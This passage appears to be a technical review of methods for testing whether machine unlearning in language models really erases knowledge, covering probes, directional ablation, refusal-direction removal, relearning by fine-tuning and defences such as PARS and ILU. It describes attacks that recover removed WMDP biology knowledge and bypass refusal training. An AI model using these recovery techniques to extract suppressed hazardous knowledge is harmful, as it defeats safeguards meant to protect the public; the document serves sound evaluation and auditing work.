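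One news question was about the year in which Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. The NPO model answered 2004, while the decoder at layer 28 gave the correct year, 2005. A model that had never read the article could probably have worked out the year, because John and Furnish entered a civil partnership in December 2005, long before Meta trained Llama 2, the model in this test. The decoder's correct answer may therefore not be a recovered memory of the article.

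Each decoder is an entire output layer, although the paper calls the decoders lightweight. For the TOFU model, Llama 3.2 1B, the decoder has a row of 2,048 numbers for each of 128,256 tokens, or about 263 million numbers, roughly a fifth of the model's size. A linear probe with four options would need $4\times2{,}048+4=8{,}196$. For Zephyr-7B, the decoder has 131 million numbers, against 16,388 for the linear probe. Training a matrix this large on forgotten answers is a content-bearing attack, much like relearning that changes only the last matrix.

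The decoder also differs from the model's own output layer in two ways: it reads a different layer, and it has been trained on forgotten answers since unlearning. Training another decoder on the last layer, and comparing decoders on the other layers with it, would separate the effect of the layer from the effect of the training.

How much the decoders could have learned about the test questions depends on how the questions were split, and the paper gives only the proportions. With TOFU, a random split and a split by author would both put 320 questions in training and 80 in the test. A random split would put about 16 of each author's questions in training and four in the test, so the decoder would almost certainly train on every author and learn a good deal about each. A split by author would train it on 16 authors and test it on four others.

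If the split was random, the TOFU result could come from knowledge the model retained or from knowledge the decoder learned in training. If the split was by author, retention is the more likely explanation, though the decoder could still have learned which kinds of answers are common in TOFU.

Reisizadeh and colleagues do not report a decoder trained on a retain-only model, which would show how well a decoder can do from its training labels alone. If a retain-only model leaked as much as the unlearned ones, the result would not be evidence of retention under either split. If it leaked much less, the result would be strong evidence under a split by author. Under a random split, one doubt would remain, because the unlearned model was once trained on these authors and its hidden states may still distinguish their names more clearly than a retain-only model's do. That could help the decoder retrieve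 what it learned about each author from its training labels, even if the unlearned model had lost everything except the names.

The word-for-word news test is less vulnerable, because the text of one article is hard to predict from others unless several cover the same story. Any two news stories share some words, though, so the score should be compared with a baseline. Models probably do retain WMDP knowledge after RMU, but directional ablation is better evidence of this than a decoder trained on the answers.

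### A theorem that also covers models without the knowledge

The paper supports its experiments with a theorem about how hidden states and outputs can differ. Let $S$ be the meaning of the correct answer, $C$ the question and any answer text so far, $R$ the last hidden state, and $Z$ the next token the model writes. Choose a direction $v$. Let $\mu_S$ be the average position along $v$ of the hidden states whose correct answer is $S$, and let $\tau^2$ be the variance around that average. When a hidden state moves a distance of 1 along $v$, $\varepsilon$ is the largest change in any token's logit, leaving out the part of the change that all tokens share. The theorem gives

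$$I(S;R)\ge\tfrac12\log\!\left(1+\frac{N(\mu_S)}{\tau^2}\right),\qquad I(S;Z\mid C)\le\varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\mu_S).$$

$N(\mu_S)$ is the entropy power of $\mu_S$, which equals its variance when $\mu_S$ is normally distributed. If that variance is 4, $\tau^2=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the hidden state contains at least 1.16 bits of information about the answer and the output contains at most 0.06 bits. If $\varepsilon=0$, the output contains no information about the answer, but the bound for the hidden state is the same.

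However, of the two bounds, only the one for the output holds the question fixed. Suppose a retain-only model is given one question whose answer is "historical fiction" and another whose answer is "Lyon". Its hidden states will differ because the questions differ, so $\mu_S$ can vary with the answer, and the bound for the hidden state can be well above zero even though the model has never learned either fact. As in Pimentel and colleagues' result, the question determines the answer, and the hidden state identifies the question.

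Holding the question $C$ fixed causes the opposite problem. Each TOFU question has one correct answer, so $C$ determines $S$, and $I(S;Z\mid C)$ is zero for every model, even the original model when it openly gives the correct answer. Holding the question fixed for the hidden state as well would make $I(S;R\mid C)$ zero, and the gap would disappear.

Another problem is that the proof assumes the variation around $\mu_S$ is random noise, independent of the question and the answer. But the model computes $R$ from $C$ without any randomness, so the question and answer determine that variation completely. It can be independent of them only if it is zero, which the formula doesn't allow.

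The observation behind the theorem, that an output layer can ignore a direction that carries an answer, is still correct. Experiments would have to show whether unlearning leaves answers along such directions.

### Training a model against the decoder

Reisizadeh and colleagues also propose a defence, Probe-Adversarial Representation Suppression (PARS). It trains decoders on several layers while it unlearns, and rewards the model for making them fail. If $\theta$ is the model's weights and $\phi^*(\theta)$ the best decoders for those weights, PARS minimises

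$$L_{\text{forget}}(\theta)+\alpha L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)-\frac{\beta}{|P|}\,L_{\text{probe}}(\theta,\phi^*(\theta)),$$

where $P$ is the set of layers with decoders, $L_{\text{probe}}$ is the decoders' total loss on the forget set, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the weights of the terms. The forget term is NPO's. On TOFU, PARS used four layers, with $\alpha=6$ and $\beta=0.5$, and it added about two hours of training.

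| TOFU model | Forgotten questions answered | The same after relearning | Leakage over 64 sampled answers | Retained questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 26.7% | not tested | 84.3% | 30.9% |
| NPO | 18.6% | 20.4% | 75.9% | 29.6% |
| RMU | 17.4% | 26.4% | 96.7% | 35.4% |
| PARS | 13.0% | 20.4% | 73.7% | 34.7% |

These results are weaker than those in the paper's introduction, which reports perfect forgetting on TOFU and an 82.7% reduction in leakage over 64 samples. In the table, PARS still answers 13% of the questions it was trained to forget, and its leakage is only about 13% below the original model's. After relearning, it answers the same number of questions as NPO, so the extra penalty gave no lasting advantage on this test.

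PARS did better on MUSE-News. After relearning, it scored 26.8 for reproducing the articles, compared with 41.3 for SAM, a version of NPO designed to resist relearning. On questions about the news, PARS scored 45.3 and SAM scored 50.1. The PARS scores are 35% and 10% lower than SAM's, though the paper's introduction gives reductions of 61% and 19%.

Some evidence suggests that PARS may have overcorrected the TOFU model. A standard score for whether a text was in a model's training data was −104.6 for PARS and between −1.8 and −6.3 for the other models. The paper treats lower scores as better, but the proper target is the retain-only model's score, and a model never trained on text about these authors seems unlikely to score as low as −104.6.

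### Splits, random labels and description length

The simplest remedy is to split by person or topic. With $G$ groups, the tester trains one probe for each group, leaving that group out, and averages the results:

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac1G\sum_{g=1}^{G}\mathrm{Acc}_g(\text{probe trained without group }g).$$

Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, use a similar design to look for signs of memorised text. They leave out one sequence at a time and test whether a pattern learned from the others also appears in the one left out. They find such a pattern in several models, including the small Pythia-70M, so the probes have not merely memorised their training sequences. However, a general sign of memorisation doesn't show what the text contained.

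Group splits don't remove skewed answers, and some test sets have no clear groups. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measure how much a probe can learn by itself by giving it labels that mean nothing. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. For the *control task*, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and used it wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them word by word. The difference between its accuracies on the real and random labels is its *selectivity*:

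$$\text{selectivity}=\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{real}}-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{control}}.$$

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probes are almost equally accurate on the real labels, but the one with 1,000 units can learn nearly any labels. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, did not reliably improve selectivity.

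For TOFU, a tester could give each author a random label from A to D and use it for every question about that author. If the training and test groups share authors, a probe can predict these labels by recognising the author, and its accuracy shows how serious that leak could be. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* uses two controls of this kind. One gives all hidden states from the same position in a chain of reasoning the same random label. The other shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, which tests whether the probe has learned anything besides position. On average, the real probes' AUC was 0.284 higher than the shuffled probes' in the Llama model and 0.263 higher in the Qwen model.

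Selectivity is harder to compare between models, because the accuracy on random labels also depends on the hidden states. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that a method that other evidence suggested was selective still scored 74.48% on randomly assigned parts of speech. Hidden states that clearly identify a word make its random label easier to learn. Unlearning could therefore raise a probe's selectivity just by making the authors' names harder to identify from the hidden states. A control can also randomise the hidden states instead of the labels, and *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) shows that the two kinds of control are equivalent in theory.

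Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much training a probe needs as well as how accurate it becomes. Imagine sending the correct labels to someone who has the hidden states but not the labels. Without a probe, each label costs $\log_2 K$ bits, where $K$ is the number of options. After each block of labels, both sides train the same probe on everything sent so far and use its predictions to compress the next block. If the blocks end at $t_1<t_2<\dots<t_S=n$, the total cost is

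$$L=t_1\log_2K-\sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2p_i\bigl(y_{t_i+1},\dots,y_{t_{i+1}}\mid h_{t_i+1},\dots,h_{t_{i+1}}\bigr),$$

where $p_i$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ labels.

For example, in a set of 80 four-option questions, the first ten answers take 2 bits each to encode. Suppose the next ten take 1.5 bits each, the following 20 take 1 bit each, and the last 40 take half a bit each. The total is $20+15+20+20=75$ bits, compared with 160 without a probe. If the facts are unrelated and the model has lost them, the training labels don't help the probe predict the next block of answers, and the total can't average less than 160 bits.

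This measure can detect differences that don't show up in accuracy. At ELMo's lowest layer, Voita and Titov's probe was more accurate on random part-of-speech labels (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%). But transmitting the random labels took 302,000 bits, compared with 173,000 for the real ones, because the probe had to memorise the random label for each word.

A plot of test accuracy against the number of training labels gives similar information in a simpler form. A probe that reaches 72% with 40 labels and 74% with 320 has probably found a direction the model already had. One that climbs from 30% to 70% over the same range may be learning facts about each author from the labels. Neither the plot nor the description length can rule out a skewed set of answers as the explanation, since a probe needs only about ten labels to learn that most answers are "French".

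### The same probe on other models

A retain-only model accounts for skewed answers, because its probe trains on the same questions and labels. An untrained model is a weaker substitute. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews studies in which probes extracted significant information even from random features. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, a linear probe for parts of speech scored 96.3% on an untrained network given ELMo's word vectors and 97.2% on ELMo itself. For facts about people, an untrained model might set the baseline too low, because it may represent names and questions so poorly that the probe can't use patterns it would easily find in a trained model.

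Another trained model is a poor control if it has learned the same facts. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. Probes on another model's hidden states often did about as well as probes on the model's own. The models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions, so evidence that one would answer correctly also predicted that the other would. On only the questions where the models differed, the model's own hidden states had an advantage of about 5%. An auditor who used such a model as a control could therefore mistake retained knowledge for something the probe had learned from its labels.

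Testers can also train a baseline classifier on the question's features, without any hidden states. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a study of when models invent answers, used this kind of baseline. It reports that hidden states improved predictions of whether an answer was correct by at most about three points, which was within the noise. This kind of baseline takes little computation and works for WMDP, which has no retain-only model.

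The following results are invented. In each case, a tester has rewritten the 400 TOFU questions as multiple-choice questions with four options, trained five probes, and tested each on a different fifth of the questions. The share retained is the unlearned model's lead over the retain-only model, divided by the original model's lead over the retain-only model.

| Split | Original | Unlearned | Retain-only | Share retained | Reading |
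|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 90% | 70% | 68% | 9% | The labels taught the probe nearly all it needed for this score. There is no clear evidence of retention. |
| Random | 90% | 70% | 45% | 56% | The model probably kept some facts, but it may only have kept the authors' names distinct. The tester should repeat the test with a split by author. |
| By author | 75% | 60% | 30% | 67% | The model very likely kept many of the facts. Common patterns in the answers could explain the retain-only model's extra 5 points above chance. |
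| By author | 32% | 30% | 28% | 50% | The probe barely works even on the original model, so the test can't show whether the unlearned model kept anything. |

With 400 questions, the difference between two of these scores has a standard error of about 3 points, and somewhat more if answers about the same author tend to be right or wrong together. The 2-point differences in the first and last rows could easily be due to chance. The 50% in the last row is one such difference divided by another that is almost as small, so the tester shouldn't report it.

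## Deciding what a recovery, or a failure to recover, shows

An unlearned model's score can rise after ablation or steering even if the model has retained none of the tested facts. Any large disturbance might have had the same effect, or the model may have regained general abilities that unlearning had damaged. The tester may have picked a setting that raised the score by chance, or used a question format that reveals the answer. The quickest checks should come first, because a result that fails one needs no further testing.

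A 2026 replication is useful for working through these checks because it ran the same attacks on six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta. Three came from RMU, NPO and gradient difference (GradDiff). A fourth came from IDK-AP, which trains the model to say "I don't know" about the forgotten subject while preserving its other answers. The other two came from ILU-RMU and NPO-ILU, which add a defence against fine-tuning to RMU and NPO respectively.

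The experimenter tried to recover WMDP biology answers by removing a refusal direction, removing the average difference between the original and unlearned models' hidden states on forget-set prompts, and fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Removing the refusal direction recovered nothing, and the table omits it. The original model scored 73.2%.

| Model | Biology before | After ablation | Share of the gap recovered | After mathematics | Share of the gap recovered | MMLU before and after mathematics |
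|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.0% | 53.9% | 57% | 69.5% | 92% | 62.5%, 59.2% |
| ILU-RMU | 34.3% | 57.9% | 61% | 57.8% | 61% | 65.3%, 59.4% |
| NPO | 26.6% | 56.4% | 64% | 49.3% | 48% | 54.6%, 52.8% |
| IDK-AP | 34.9% | 42.1% | 19% | 40.4% | 14% | 47.3%, 41.1% |
| GradDiff | 26.4% | no confirmed recovery | | 54.1% | 59% | 24.9%, 54.7% |
| NPO-ILU | 27.2% | no confirmed recovery | | 44.3% | 37% | 54.7%, 57.1% |

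### Random and matched directions

Ablating random directions, or a control direction computed by the same procedure, produced no significant recovery, so the gains in the table depended on which direction the experimenter removed.

Ablating a random direction is a weak control, though, because it changes the hidden states very little. In 4,096 dimensions, the component it removes is typically about 1/64 as long as the hidden state. In an RMU model, the hidden states for forgotten topics nearly all point the same way, so ablating the direction they share can remove most of their length. A fairer control changes the hidden states by the same amount. The tester can subtract a random vector with the same length as the component that ablation removes, or ablate a direction that separates two harmless topics and along which the hidden states have a similarly large component.

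*Auditing Post-Training Unlearning in Diffusion Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows how much the choice of control can matter, although it concerns making a model forget, not recovering what it forgot. It used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks hidden states into many simpler features, to select directions for unlearning cybersecurity. The selected directions lowered accuracy from 43.0% to 41.2%, while random features from the same autoencoder lowered it only to 42.5%. But directions made of random noise lowered it slightly more than the selected ones did, to 41.1%, and to 40.5% once the experimenters had matched their initial strength.

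The control should also act on the same part of the model as the intervention being tested. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, switched off the ten attention heads (units that move information between tokens) that contributed most to the answer letters in Llama-3.1-8B. The probability of the correct letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.65. Switching off ten random heads in the same layers hardly changed the probability.

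A tester needs to compare the direction with at least 19 random ones to meet the usual 5% threshold, because a direction that is no better than random has a one in 20 chance of beating all 19.

### General ability before and after

During the mathematics training, the RMU model's biology score rose by 41.4 points while its MMLU score fell by 3.3, so a general improvement can't explain the biology gain.

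A recovery of general ability could explain much of GradDiff's gain on biology. The model's MMLU score rose from 24.9%, no better than guessing, to 54.7% after fine-tuning. That rise of 29.8 points is close to the 27.7 points it gained on biology. Unlearning had apparently left the model unable to answer multiple-choice questions on any subject, and fine-tuning restored that ability. Its biology score would then have risen even if unlearning had erased every hazardous fact.

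The model can't have learned biology from school mathematics, so any biology that came back was already in its weights. The score doesn't show whether this was the biology that unlearning should have removed. NPO-ILU finished with a slightly higher MMLU score than GradDiff but a biology score ten points lower. This may mean that GradDiff recovered some forgotten knowledge as well, but the two models differ in too many ways to be sure.

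MMLU can miss damage that is confined to the forgotten topic. In *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, Arditi and Chughtai (2024) encountered this problem with Zephyr-7B, which replied to hazardous questions with gibberish after RMU. Removing one direction for biology and one for cybersecurity mostly restored fluent text, but the answers still seemed to differ from the original model's. Fluency alone therefore couldn't show that the knowledge had returned, so they measured that separately with WMDP scores. Łucki and colleagues later built on this early experiment.

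### The same attack on a retain-only model

To repeat an ablation on TOFU's retain-only model, the tester needs a direction computed in the same way. If the attack removed the average difference between the original and unlearned models' activations, the tester computes that difference between the original and retain-only models instead. The tester then removes it from the retain-only model, trying the same layers. Only the unlearned model's extra gain over the retain-only model is evidence of retention.

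One retain-only model may not be enough, because two training runs on the same data give slightly different models. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, trained such a model three times in each of five model families and compared the losses on individual forgotten facts. In a typical family, 90% of the differences between runs were below 0.93 nats, or a factor of 2.5 in the answer's probability. In the noisiest family, 90% were below 2.92 nats, a factor of about 19. With TOFU, a tester can train several retain-only models and use the variation among them to judge how small a difference is worth interpreting.

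### Choosing settings on separate questions

Suppose a tester tries 16 settings of an attack, all useless, on a model that answers 30% of 1,273 questions correctly. Each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points. The best of 16 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard errors above the mean, so the best setting appears to gain

$$1.77\times\sqrt{\frac{0.3\times0.7}{1273}}\approx 0.023,$$

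or 2.3 points, by luck. About one time in 20, it will appear to gain more than 3.5 points.

As with probes, neighbouring layers give similar results, so luck usually adds less than this. The tester can remove the problem by choosing the setting on separate questions. Using 273 of the questions to choose and the other 1,000 to test raises the standard error only from 1.3 to 1.4 points.

The replication tried 16 combinations of layer and token averaging on each of the four models whose unlearning didn't involve RMU. IDK-AP's gain of 7.2 points is about three times what luck would add on average, so it is probably real. But the model still scored 42.1%, below the 46% from always choosing the longest option, so the gain may have little to do with biology.

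### Written answers beside multiple choice

A model may choose the right option in a multiple-choice test without being able to state the fact. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) found that models could often answer questions from popular benchmarks when shown only the options. It recommends having the model write its own answer without seeing the options, then having another model compare that answer with a reference.

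The choice of answer format can reverse a conclusion. Feng and colleagues tested the RMU model on WMDP biology questions, using the optimised prefix from Łucki and colleagues. The model scored 53.9% when it was scored on the answer letters and 26.3% when it had to write its answers. The prefix improved the model's choice of letters much more than its ability to produce the answers.

In the six-model replication, the experimenter read the text the model wrote for questions where ablation had changed its answer. For comparison, the experimenter also read the text for questions that the model had answered correctly both before and after ablation.

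| Answers | Reasoning supports the correct answer | Correct choice without support | Contradictory or incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, changed | 40% | 23% | 37% |
| RMU, correct throughout | 63% | 0% | 37% |
| ILU-RMU, changed | 47% | 10% | 43% |
| ILU-RMU, correct throughout | 60% | 10% | 30% |

Only 40% to 47% of the changed answers had supporting reasoning, but cutting the measured recovery by half for that reason would be too harsh, because the figure was only 60% to 63% among answers that were correct all along. Contradictions were also far more common in both unlearned models than in the original Llama model (about 7%), even on questions where ablation had changed nothing. Much of the poor reasoning therefore came from unlearning, not from the attack. The samples were small, though. The percentages are consistent with about 30 answers per row, and if that is the sample size, the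 difference between 40% and 63% could be chance.

In the most extreme case, NPO, ablation closed 64% of the gap on biology, more than for any other model, but the model wrote incoherent text whatever the prompt, so nobody could learn much biology from it. Still, by the earlier formula, its multiple-choice score of 56.4% needs about 410 bits of information about the answers, roughly twice what the longest-option rule accounts for. We can reasonably conclude that NPO's weights retain some information about the answers, but not that the model can explain them.

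### When the test supplies the answer

Some tests show the model a candidate answer and ask whether the answer is right. In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, Proud and Fram (2026) trained two copies of Qwen3-8B to refuse geography questions, and to name a plausible wrong place if someone removed the refusals. Both copies refused all 159 test questions, such as "What is the capital of Canada?"

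Proud and Fram then had a much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, suggest answers, such as Toronto, Vancouver and Ottawa. They asked the larger model a yes-or-no question about each suggestion and chose the one for which the model most strongly preferred "Yes" to "No". When the correct answer was among the suggestions, this method picked it 90.8% of the time on average with the refusing models and 96.2% of the time with the original Qwen3-8B.

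The 90.8% excludes every question for which the small model did not produce the right answer. Over all 159 facts, the refusing models were right 83.7% of the time. The small model's majority answer alone was right 85.2% of the time. The small model had already produced nearly all the right answers, so the larger one only had to pick them out.

The refusing models recognised the correct answers. They judged each suggestion separately, without seeing how often the small model had made it, so their choices are good evidence that refusal training had left the knowledge in place. But 90.8% is a poor estimate of how much an attacker could get out of the refusing models, since the small model could supply just as many answers by itself. Proud and Fram also examined some of the 159 facts while designing the experiment, which may have made the result look slightly better.

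*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* avoids the second model by building the list from the tested model's own sampled answers. But the list then always includes something the model recognises, even when it doesn't know the answer. The paper therefore measures how strongly the model recognises its top candidate, and compares this with a baseline of questions whose answers the model never knew.

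Proud and Fram found a similar gap between formats with RMU. They tried 24 configurations on geography facts in Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. The eight that edited layer 27 lowered the models' accuracy at ranking possible completions to between 47% and 60%. When Proud and Fram ranked the completions by the probability the models gave to "Yes", the models picked the right answer for every fact tested. All 24 configurations damaged other abilities more than Proud and Fram had allowed, so none is an example of selective unlearning that succeeded except in one format.

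Their experiment with invented facts about film directors shows a wider gap but is harder to interpret. They trained Qwen3-8B to refuse questions about the directors and added a defence designed to mislead attackers about which direction controls refusal. Five of 12 models passed the initial checks. Removing one or three directions lowered these models' refusal rates from at least 98.6% to at most 3.1%. The five models then wrote the right name for between 0% and 46.4% of 416 test questions, compared with 56.5% to 61.1% for models without the defence. Yet the five models ranked the right director first among four for 94% to 99% of the questions in a development set.

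Proud and Fram point out three limits of their study. They measured writing and ranking on different questions. They only accepted attacks that kept ranking accuracy at 90% or more on the development set, which partly guarantees the high ranking scores. And they searched for directions that stopped refusals, so a search for directions that restored answers might have recovered more. The poor written answers could therefore mean either that the defence was still working or that the attack had damaged the model.

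### Wrong directions and missed layers

The replication's refusal test shows that a failed recovery can mean little. The experimenter first checked whether each direction controlled refusals of held-out harmful requests. Removing the direction eliminated refusals only in the ILU-RMU model, where the refusal rate fell from 98% to 0%. In the RMU model, it eliminated only some of them. IDK-AP no longer refused any harmful requests, so there were no refusals to remove, and the other three models were too incoherent to test properly.

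Removing the refusal direction from ILU-RMU recovered no biology performance, and the 95% confidence interval ruled out a gain above 1.4 points. Removing the average difference between its activations and the original model's closed 61% of the gap, so the first test failed because it removed the wrong direction. A tester who had run only the first test might have wrongly reported that the knowledge was gone.

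A multiple-choice test might also have missed answers that refusal was blocking. Epifantsev and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B almost never refuse multiple-choice WMDP questions, even ones they usually refuse when the options are missing. In Llama, they traced this to the instruction to reply with a single letter, which lowered the probability of a refusal's first word from about 0.5 to 0.05. Removing the refusal direction left the model's choice of letters essentially unchanged. If refusal blocks only written answers, a multiple-choice test can't detect their return. This won't hold for every model, since Łucki and colleagues' refusal training did lower multiple-choice scores.

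Ablating even a well-chosen direction can fail to recover much of the knowledge still in the weights. Ablation raised the RMU version of Llama 3 to 53.9%, and fine-tuning on school mathematics raised it to 69.5%. Mathematics problems contain no biology, so ablation had missed at least 15.6 points that were recoverable from the weights, or about 450 bits by the earlier formula. Counting everything ablation failed to recover as erased would imply that RMU erased 43% of the lost accuracy, but the fine-tuning result lowers that to at most 8%.

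Arditi and Chughtai drew that kind of conclusion from Zephyr-7B, attributing the part they couldn't recover to a deeper form of unlearning. They suggested that RMU had shifted the outputs of useful neurons towards the disruptive direction, so that the neurons no longer served their original function. Their preliminary checks were inconclusive, and Łucki and colleagues later recovered the rest by removing a different direction at each layer.

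Ablation is sometimes a more sensitive test than fine-tuning. For NPO, ablation reached 56.4%, while fine-tuning on mathematics reached only 49.3%. A tester should therefore run several kinds of attack and treat the highest credible score as a lower limit on what the model retained.

Sometimes the answer is present but the tester reads the model's output the wrong way. Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, taught a model the postcodes and other details of 400 invented people, then unlearned some of them with a form of gradient ascent. When asked directly, the model usually produced nonsense. Rounding its weights to lower precision, which had revealed forgotten knowledge in other studies, recovered little. But gradient ascent makes the forgotten characters improbable, so choosing the *least* likely letter or digit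 at each step recovered up to 97% of the postcodes, even though that rule contains no information about anyone's address.

Jang and colleagues also overstated their result when they described RMU's resistance to their prompts as robust removal of knowledge, since other attacks succeed against RMU.

### Damage and positive controls

An attack can also fail because it breaks the model, as ablation did to the Zephyr-7B model that had unlearned cybersecurity with NPO. This damage usually shows up in the MMLU score. A less obvious cause of failure is numerical precision. Proud and Fram made a model forget how to program in Perl, then retrained it on eight examples with a very low learning rate. About 82% of the recovery vanished when they tested the model at 16-bit precision instead of 32-bit, because many of the weight changes were so small that rounding erased them. Larger learning rates avoided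 the problem.

The best protection against reading too much into a failed attack is a positive control, a model that is known to retain the facts and on which the same attack should succeed. Proud and Fram used RMU models as the control when they tested a method that deletes selected components of the weights. Their attacks recovered less than half of what RMU had removed, so they didn't run the attacks on the weight-deletion method, where a failure would have been uninformative.

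They could conclude more from their tests of PISCES, a method that edits features linked to a concept. They applied it to Harry Potter and the Republic of Ireland in Gemma 2 2B. Their attacks restored the removed knowledge in most of the comparable RMU models but not in the PISCES models. The PISCES models learned five of eight invented facts, compared with six for the original model, so the edit hadn't simply destroyed their ability to learn.

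Resistance to recovery after a PISCES edit may not be evidence of erasure, because several models with the same edit applied to random features also resisted recovery, although the edit had removed less from them. The resistance may come from how PISCES changes the weights and have little to do with finding the right features. Proud and Fram treat the result as inconclusive.

### Defences that anticipate the test

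Failure means less if the developer trained the model to withstand the same attack, for the same reason that a good audit score means less after training against the audit. ILU, short for invariant LLM unlearning, is a likely example. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning*, add a penalty to the unlearning loss:

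$$\ell_{\text{unlearn}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\bigl\lVert\nabla_{w}\,\ell(w\circ\theta;D)\big|_{w=1}\bigr\rVert^2.$$

Here $D$ is an unrelated dataset and $w$ is a dummy multiplier on the model's predictions. The penalty is small when a slight change in $w$ would hardly affect the loss on $D$. It is meant to make later fine-tuning on $D$ undo less of the unlearning.

By default $D$ is GSM8K, the dataset used for fine-tuning in the six-model replication. If the released models followed this default, the replication tested ILU against the same fine-tuning it was trained to resist. Fine-tuning on GSM8K closed 92% of the gap for ordinary RMU and 61% for ILU-RMU, so ILU seems to have helped. It did not help against ablation, which recovered 57% for RMU and 61% for ILU-RMU.

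Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned Zephyr-7B on five other datasets, including news classification and film reviews, and ILU held up about as well as it had on GSM8K. It was weaker against direct relearning. Training on 60 samples from the forget set lowered the error rate on WMDP biology from 68% to 54% for RMU with ILU, and from 68% to 36% for plain RMU.

Proud and Fram found the opposite pattern in refusals. They trained three models to keep refusing while ablation removed their refusal direction, and those models still refused at least 88.8% of questions after an ablation attack. Models given ordinary refusal training refused none after the same attack. But eight steps of fine-tuning removed most refusals from both kinds of model, so resistance to one attack shows little about resistance to others.

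### Without a retain-only model

Yang and Yeung examined how much a tester can determine about unlearning without a retain-only model. They use "probes" to mean test phrasings and facts, and don't train classifiers. They taught nine small language models invented facts, four to forget and four to keep, using five random seeds for each model, which gave 45 cases. They then produced 820 unlearned models. They also trained a retain-only model for every case to check whether a test that doesn't use one gives the right result.

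Their main test compares the forgotten facts with invented facts of the same kind that nobody ever taught the model. For each fact $i$, it measures how the loss of the unlearned model $C$ differs from that of the model before it learned any of the facts, $M_0$:

$$\Delta_i=\ell_C(i)-\ell_{M_0}(i).$$

If $\Delta_i$ tends to be lower for the forgotten facts than for the untaught ones, the unlearned model still retains some information about the forgotten facts. The test uses phrasings that appeared in neither the teaching nor the unlearning. Using new phrasings matters even when a retain-only model is available. Unlearned models that looked close enough to the retain-only model on the training phrasings still had losses 2.82 nats lower on new phrasings of the forgotten facts than on facts they had never learned.

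The test needs enough untaught facts to be able to reject the null hypothesis, and adding them requires no extra training. With four forgotten and four untaught facts, there are 70 ways to divide the ranks between the two groups, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/70, or 1.4%. Testing 20 models at once requires a p-value below 0.25% for the first rejection, which the test cannot produce however much a model has retained. With 16 untaught facts instead of four, there are 4,845 ways to divide the ranks, and the smallest possible p-value is about 0.02%.

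With 16 untaught facts, the test rejected the original model in all 45 cases and accepted the retain-only model in 44. The retain-only model met all the fixed limits on other kinds of damage in only one case, so a tester who relied on those limits would have rejected nearly every perfect result.

Passing the test doesn't establish that the facts were erased. Only 28% of the unlearned models that passed showed as little familiarity with the forgotten facts as with the untaught ones, to within the variation between training runs. Yang and Yeung also deliberately suppressed the forgotten answers in the original model by subtracting 10 from their logits and changing nothing else. This model passed the test in 28 cases and all of their output tests in 12. Reading the hidden states before the subtraction would have revealed the suppression immediately.

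Their final procedure returned a verdict of "uncertified" in 30 of the 45 cases, even though they had used retain-only models to set its limits.

Comparison with untaught facts does not work well on TOFU. TOFU's answers are partly predictable from their style, so the retain-only model has a loss of about 0.5 to 2 nats on the forgotten answers, compared with about 8 on new questions. The test rejected all 16 unlearned models in each of three runs, because even proper unlearning would not raise the loss on the forgotten answers to the level of the new ones. WMDP probably has the same problem, since its answers are also partly predictable.

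For Zephyr-7B or Llama 3 on WMDP, a tester can therefore show that knowledge remains if a low-information attack raises the score well beyond what such clues could explain. The patching method of Lee and colleagues can still rank unlearned models, but it can't set the score at which a model counts as having forgotten. If every attack fails, the tester should report the result as "undetermined" and list the attacks tried.

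| Results | Warranted conclusion |
|---|---|
| A low-information attack works, equally strong control directions don't, general ability is steady, and the retain-only model gains little | The weights retained the knowledge. The excess over the retain-only model is a lower limit on how much. |
| The same, without a retain-only model, and the score is well above what clues in the questions allow | The weights very probably retained knowledge, but the amount is uncertain. |
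| Equally strong random directions work just as well | The chosen direction isn't special. Only a retain-only model can show whether the gain reflects retention. |
| The retain-only model gains as much as the unlearned one | The attack or the questions account for the gain. There is no evidence of retention. |
| Biology and MMLU scores rise together from near chance | General ability returned. Whether the forgotten facts did is undetermined. |
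| Letter choices improve but the written answers are incoherent | The weights may hold information about the answers. The model hasn't shown that it can state them. |
| The model picks the right answer from a list but won't write it | The model recognises the answer, if a model that never learned it does clearly worse on the same list. |
| Ablation fails and fine-tuning on unrelated text succeeds, with general ability steady | The weights very probably retained the knowledge. Ablation used the wrong direction or too few of them. |
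| Every attack fails, and the same attacks also fail on a model known to retain the facts | Nothing follows about the unlearned model. |
| One attack fails on a model that its developer trained to resist it | The model resists that attack. Other kinds of attack still need testing. |
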